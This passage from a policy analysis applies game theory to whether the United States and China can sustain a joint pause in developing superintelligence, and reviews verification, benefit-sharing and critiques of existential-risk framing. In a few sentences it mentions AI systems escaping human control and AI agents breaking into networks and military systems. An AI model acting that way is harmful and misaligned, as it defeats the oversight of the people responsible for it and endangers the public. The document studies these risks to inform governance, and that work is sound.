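If p were zero, the two states would face a prisoner's dilemma. Each would do better by racing whatever the other did, but they would end up with 5 each instead of the 6 they could have had by both pausing. If p is above 3.6%, a state does better by pausing when its rival has paused, even if it cares only about its own outcome.

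If the state expects its rival to race, its expected payoff is −100p from pausing and 5(1 − p) − 100p from racing. Racing is better by 5(1 − p), which is more than zero unless catastrophe is certain. The expected loss of 100p is the same either way because the rival has already exposed both states to the danger.

Above 3.6%, a joint pause and a joint race are both stable, since neither state gains by changing course alone. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) calls this a trust dilemma. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), published by RAND, an American research organisation, reaches a similar result in general terms. In its model, a country that accelerates alone raises its chance of coming first from one half to 1 − x. If coming first is worth A and coming second is worth B, the gain is (0.5 − x)(A − B). Both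 countries can stick to a slower pace if the shared harm from reckless development exceeds that gain, but both accelerate if it is smaller. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also found that adding existential risk to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

### When one state is less worried

The two states may not share an estimate of p. Suppose a calm state puts it at 1% and a worried state at 10%. Each then expects these average results for itself:

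| | Calm state (1%) | Worried state (10%) |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 6 | 6 |
| It races alone | 8.9 | −1 |
| It pauses alone | −1 | −10 |
| Both race | 3.95 | −5.5 |

The calm state does better by racing, whatever its rival does. The worried state would much prefer a joint pause, but it can see that the calm state will race, so it races too, for a payoff of −5.5 rather than the −10 it would get by pausing alone. Making the worried state more worried would change nothing, because the obstacle is the calm state's estimate of the risk.

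Agreement can fail even if both states hold the same belief, because each must also expect the other to act on it. The table shows how confident a state has to be that its rival will pause before pausing becomes its own better choice:

| Shared estimate of p | Confidence needed |
|---|---|
| 4% | 92% |
| 5% | 76% |
| 10% | 39% |
| 20% | 18% |

A shared belief in the danger makes agreement possible. The more both states fear it, the less assurance they need, though they always need some.

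### What the numbers assume

In the game, one racer is as dangerous as two. But if a second racer adds enough danger, a worried state should pause even when its rival does not. For example, if one racer creates a 10% risk, pausing alone is better when a joint race would raise the risk above about 14%.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful on this point in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* In their model, a state that pauses for safety can still win, and the world is safe if it does, while a state that wins by racing causes a catastrophe 15% of the time. If the rivals are evenly matched, the winner takes all and there is little doubt about the technology, a joint pause is stable once a catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Above about 8.9 times, each state should pause even if the other races. If one state is well ahead, it may pause while the other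 races to catch up.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change how fast they develop AI at any time, and suggest that their results might also apply to the United States and China. Safety research advances steadily, and the risk of disaster depends on how far the leading firm's AI is ahead of it. At low risk, both firms race. At intermediate risk, racing and restraint are both stable, and at high risk only restraint is. The leader pauses until either safety research or its rival catches up, and it can do this without an agreement because pausing reduces the danger.

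In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion. Tan assumes that the race is already under way and that coming second is worth almost nothing. The harm from catastrophe then cancels out, as it did for the state facing a racer in the game above. A worse catastrophe therefore deters no one and only enlarges what Tan calls the "suicide region", in which rational players deploy AI even though they expect to lose by it.

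These models differ mainly in whether one country's restraint makes the world much safer. If American companies are far ahead and the risk depends on the most advanced AI system, the United States can reduce the danger by slowing down alone. If Chinese companies are only months behind, a lone American pause gains little time. The leading country therefore gains more from acting on its fear of AI when its lead is large, although governments may be less inclined to worry then.

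A joint pause also becomes stable at a lower probability of catastrophe if a government rates catastrophe as worse. The threshold is 0.4% for a government that rates it at −1,000 and 20% for one that rates it at −10.

Governments may respond more to their rivals' choices than to the size of the risk, as people seemed to in one experiment. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, analysed the choices of 338 people who played a race in pairs. Unsafe development moved a player 1.5 steps per round instead of one, but added to the chance of a setback if that player won or tied. The maximum chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The researchers had predicted safer play at 90% than at 60% but found no significant difference. The best predictor of an unsafe choice was an unsafe choice by the opponent in the previous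 round. Falling behind also seemed to encourage unsafe play, though less consistently. The finding about opponents came from an exploratory analysis, and the experiment did not directly test shared danger because players risked only their own winnings.

### What assurance would take

Inspection can help keep a state in an agreement even if it is less worried about the danger. Suppose both states have agreed to pause, and inspectors may catch a secret race early enough for the other state to start racing on equal terms. The calm state, which puts p at 1%, expects 8.9 if it cheats successfully and 3.95 if the inspectors catch it, compared with 6 if it keeps the agreement. It should therefore keep the agreement if the inspectors would catch it more than about 59% of the time. Even a state that sees no danger at all should do so if the chance of detection is above 80%, because a joint pause is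 a little better for it than a joint race.

Cheating is hard to catch early enough because AI companies use their best models internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint becomes harder to sustain as this delay grows, because a firm can build a bigger lead before its rival notices. Testing released models would therefore not be enough. Inspectors would also have to see what a company is training and how it uses the results in its own research.

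*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty that leaves verification largely to the rivals themselves. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states, each making its own efforts to verify that nobody is advancing toward superintelligence, and the treaty would accommodate governments' own intelligence gathering. This is sensible, because neither the United States nor China would stake its security on an international inspectorate it did not control. The arrangement would also mean that each country lets the other's officials near its most valuable technology.

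Rendall and colleagues doubt that limits on hardware could work forever, because better methods may eventually let developers build superintelligence on widely available computers. Tan argues that although verification may slow the research, a state has its strongest reason to break out of the agreement when it is close to success.

An agreement to share the gains could weaken that temptation. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse suggest in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that the United States and China could promise in advance that whoever wins will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. They argue that a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources is worth more to a country than a 20% chance of all of them. If a lone winner in the game has to give 3 of its 10 units to the loser, a joint pause becomes stable at a probability of about 0.9%, which is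 low enough to satisfy even the calm state. But a winner with overwhelming power would have little reason to share, so the countries would need a way to bind themselves before anyone knew who was ahead.

### Does it distract from present harms?

Many critics of the existential framing fear that it draws attention away from people AI is hurting now. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

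Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this on the public in three online experiments with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about existential threats from AI. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that they differed in content but not tone. Participants then rated AI's capabilities, how likely various outcomes were and how much those outcomes would matter.

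The headlines about extinction raised participants' belief that AI could cause an existential disaster by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which participants in every group considered more likely than existential ones.

One contrary result came from the second experiment, in which people who had read about existential threats rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests, and it did not appear in the larger third experiment.

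The experiments are good evidence that a reader can worry about both dangers. They are weaker evidence about ministries, which have limited staff, money and time. At a one-day summit, for example, the time a minister spends on loss of control is not available for deepfakes. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the results leave open what happens to official agendas, funding and regulators' attention. It cites work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas can hide documented harms.

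However, governments that stop discussing existential risk may not spend that time on present harms. At the Paris summit in 2025, they spent much of it on investment. Governments can also choose measures that help with both existential risk and present harms, such as outside tests of models and compulsory incident reports.

### Does it protect those already ahead?

A second complaint is that fear of extinction benefits the companies that issue the warnings. In September 2026 Dario Amodei called for "pacing the frontier", meaning that companies should slow work on AI's capabilities so that safety research can catch up. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon supported the idea, according to Fudenberg and Koh, and more than 1,300 computer scientists asked the US government to back an international effort to build the necessary tools. Critics warned that government intervention might mainly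 protect the profits of established firms. Krasodomski (2026), in *Is AI really getting out of control?*, thinks governments should take Anthropic's warning seriously without letting it become a pretext for entrenching American laboratories.

The objection applies only to some rules. An expensive licence for every developer would hurt newcomers most. A limit on only the most capable models would first affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and could let their competitors catch up. Restraint works this way in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where the leader stops and the follower keeps going. But if governments froze every developer at its present level, the leading companies would stay ahead.

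Poorer countries have the same worry on a larger scale, because they could spend decades buying AI from the countries that were ahead when they froze the technology. The draft treaty on superintelligence gives them some grounds for suspicion, since the first members of its governing council would be the United States and China. Its drafters argue that a small number of parties would keep the agreement flexible. A small council may well make decisions faster, but those decisions would determine what all other countries may build.

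Governments could respond to this complaint by offering money and access to technology, as the parties to the Montreal Protocol did. They could leave ordinary AI unrestricted, share the safer models and pay for computing power in countries that accept the limits. Extinction would also kill people in countries with no AI industry, so their governments have a legitimate claim to a say in setting the limits, as well as to compensation for accepting them.

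### Does it invite a race?

Warning that superintelligence could overpower humanity also implies that it would be immensely powerful, which a general may take as a reason to build it first. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AI that matches people at nearly all mental work. Trump has written "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", as Rendall and colleagues report.

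In the game, such a warning can make agreement harder if it leaves officials somewhat more afraid of AI but much more impressed by it. If they come to believe that winning alone is worth 50 instead of 10, the risk must be above 29%, rather than 3.6%, for a joint pause to be stable.

Some people who take the danger seriously have argued for racing. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that a healthy American lead would let the United States slow down at the critical moment and use the time to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China would stand by while this happened, or that the Trump administration would use its lead for safety. Katzke and Futerman think the argument defeats itself, because if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, a race to build it raises the risk of war between great powers as well as of losing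 control.

The United States and China also may not be racing for the same thing. Rendall and colleagues see little public sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that the story of a Chinese race for lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Some of those actors may believe the story, and others may want contracts or lighter regulation. Even if the story is false, repeating it could make it true by convincing Beijing that it has to race.

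The objection therefore has force, but mainly against warnings that describe only how powerful superintelligence would be. A government that hears only that will want to have it. It has much less reason to race if it also understands that nobody yet knows how to control such a system, since winning the race would not give it a system it could use.

### Is the evidence too uncertain?

In the game, a government has a reason to pause if it thinks the chance of extinction is above a few per cent. But expert estimates vary so widely that two governments could consult the same experts and reach opposite decisions.

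Uncertainty about where the danger begins may be even more damaging. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* explains that a known threshold for disaster can give countries a selfish reason to cooperate, but uncertainty about the threshold can turn the problem back into a prisoner's dilemma. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, describe an experiment in which Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg had groups of ten people contribute chips to a common pool to prevent a disaster. 80% of groups succeeded when everyone knew that the group needed exactly 150 chips, but none did when the number could be anywhere from 140 to 160. When the range was narrowed to 145 to 155, 40% succeeded.

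Hurlstone and colleagues then tested whether a warning could help groups that began uncertain. They gave 240 people $40 each and put them in groups of six. Over ten rounds, the players could pay into a fund, and if it fell short of a threshold, they lost 90% of what they had left. At first, most groups knew only that the threshold lay between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some of them learned that it lay between $108 and $132. This improved cooperation and prevented some disasters, though not reliably. A vaguer warning, that the threshold lay between $84 and $156, did not have that effect.

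Nobody knows at what level of AI capability people would lose control, so each government can tell itself that one more step is probably safe. Negotiators could still agree on a precise, measurable limit, even if the true danger begins somewhere else, and adjust it as they learn more. The experiments suggest that governments would be tempted to exceed it slightly, because a small excess would probably do no harm, so the limit would need its own penalties.

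Doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence at all helps agreement. Roussel and colleagues find that it gives states less reason to race, and that doubling their measure of this doubt roughly halves how bad a catastrophe has to be before evenly matched rivals can sustain a pause. Rapid progress could therefore make agreement harder in one way, by convincing governments that superintelligence is within reach, even as it makes the danger more believable.

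### Other ways to describe the danger

Governments have mostly negotiated about AI without using the word "existential". They have had four other main ways to describe what they want, and each has attracted different supporters:

| Framing | Whom it attracts | What it can support | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Washington, London and others worried about terrorists and hostile states | Tests before release, limits on access | A developer that loses control of its own model |
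| Incidents | Washington and Beijing; countries whose systems AI agents have entered | Prompt reports, hotlines | A first disaster too big to recover from |
| Human control | Beijing, many European governments, the signatories of the September call | Independent tests, shutdown mechanisms, perhaps inspections | A shared meaning of "control" |
| Development | India, the Group of 77, Beijing | Money, computing power, training | Any limit on frontier models |
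| Existential risk | Many scientists, some company heads, a few national leaders | Costly limits and intrusive inspections | An agreed estimate of the danger |

More governments accept the milder framings partly because doing so commits them to less. This is hard to avoid, since governments will not normally make a sacrifice larger than the harm they expect to prevent. If hackers shut down a hospital for a week, ministers have a reason to demand better security, but hardly a reason to stop the country's most profitable industry.

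"Misuse" is a poor substitute for "existential risk" because it leaves out the possibility that a country's own developers lose control of their AI. "Human control" comes closer, and a government can endorse it without predicting the end of the world. Negotiators could make the phrase much less ambiguous by specifying what they want to prevent, as the ministers at Seoul did in 2024.

Governments can agree on a rule for different reasons. One country could accept data centre inspections because it worries about bioweapons, another because it worries about runaway AI, and a third in exchange for computing power. The Montreal Protocol brought together countries with similarly mixed motives. Such an agreement may be harder to sustain when compliance becomes expensive, because a country that joined for the computing power will want to leave once it has enough of its own.

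### Does agreement need a crisis?

Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress toward global rules may become politically feasible only in a crisis, when governments can no longer ignore the consequences of doing nothing. The hotline and test ban of 1963, which followed the Cuban missile crisis, offer some support for this view. But governments signed the Montreal Protocol before ozone loss had caused a disaster, and the destruction of Hiroshima did not persuade the United States and the Soviet Union to give up nuclear weapons.

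A crisis would help most if it changed the calm state's mind. In the game, a frightening accident that raised its estimate of p from 1% to 5% would make a joint pause possible. But an accident can also show how powerful AI is. If an AI agent broke into a military network, for example, it would show both that control had failed and that AI could be a formidable weapon. If the accident that raised the estimate to 5% also doubled the apparent value of winning, from 10 to 20, a joint pause would require p to be nearly 12%, and the calm state would keep racing.

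Tan predicts that "warning shots", meaning disasters too small to end civilisation, will not slow the race, because the winner would still take nearly everything. But Abraham and colleagues note that minor accidents might provoke a public backlash that stalls development and reduces the advantage of coming first. The break-ins of 2026 do not fit either account neatly, since they moved France toward stronger language but left Washington opposed to international limits.

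Waiting for something worse would risk the outcome that governments want to avoid. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Andrea Miotti (2026), who runs the campaign group ControlAI, calls on them to ban superintelligence now "instead of waiting for another warning shot". A crisis might also leave only days for decisions, which is too little time to invent a way to inspect data centres or train the inspectors. Governments can use a crisis only if someone has already prepared the treaty and tested the inspection methods.

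### Could willing states go first?

Countries that already want limits could begin without the United States and China. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) observes that middle powers increasingly see a need to cooperate, and calls for Britain to help. The signatories of the September leaders' call and the November declaration in Paris have made a modest start.

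Others doubt that such a group can achieve much. Sebastian Mallaby argues in Chatham House's *We are at a moment of peril with AI* (2026) that Europe will have to follow the United States' lead. In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, Krasodomski (2026) is more hopeful about Britain, which he says could use its G20 presidency to seek guardrails against loss of control. But he too thinks Britain needs the support of the United States and China. The draft treaty on superintelligence starts with those two countries and adds others later.

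A coalition without the leading powers cannot pause the race, but it could make racing less profitable. Suppose other countries closed their markets to any state that raced, reducing its payoff in the game by more than 5 units. Pausing would then be the better choice for both rivals, whatever they believed about the danger and whatever each expected the other to do. That penalty is more than half the value of winning alone, and countries that depend on American models could not easily impose it. A smaller penalty would still help, because it would lower the level of fear at which a joint pause becomes stable.

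Middle powers are better placed to work on assurance. Canada and France, for example, could let each other's inspectors into the data centres that Cohere and Mistral use, to test whether inspectors can verify the size of a training run without learning how the model works. If the method protected commercial secrets, American and Chinese officials would have one less reason to refuse inspections. If it failed, Canada and France would find out while little depended on it.
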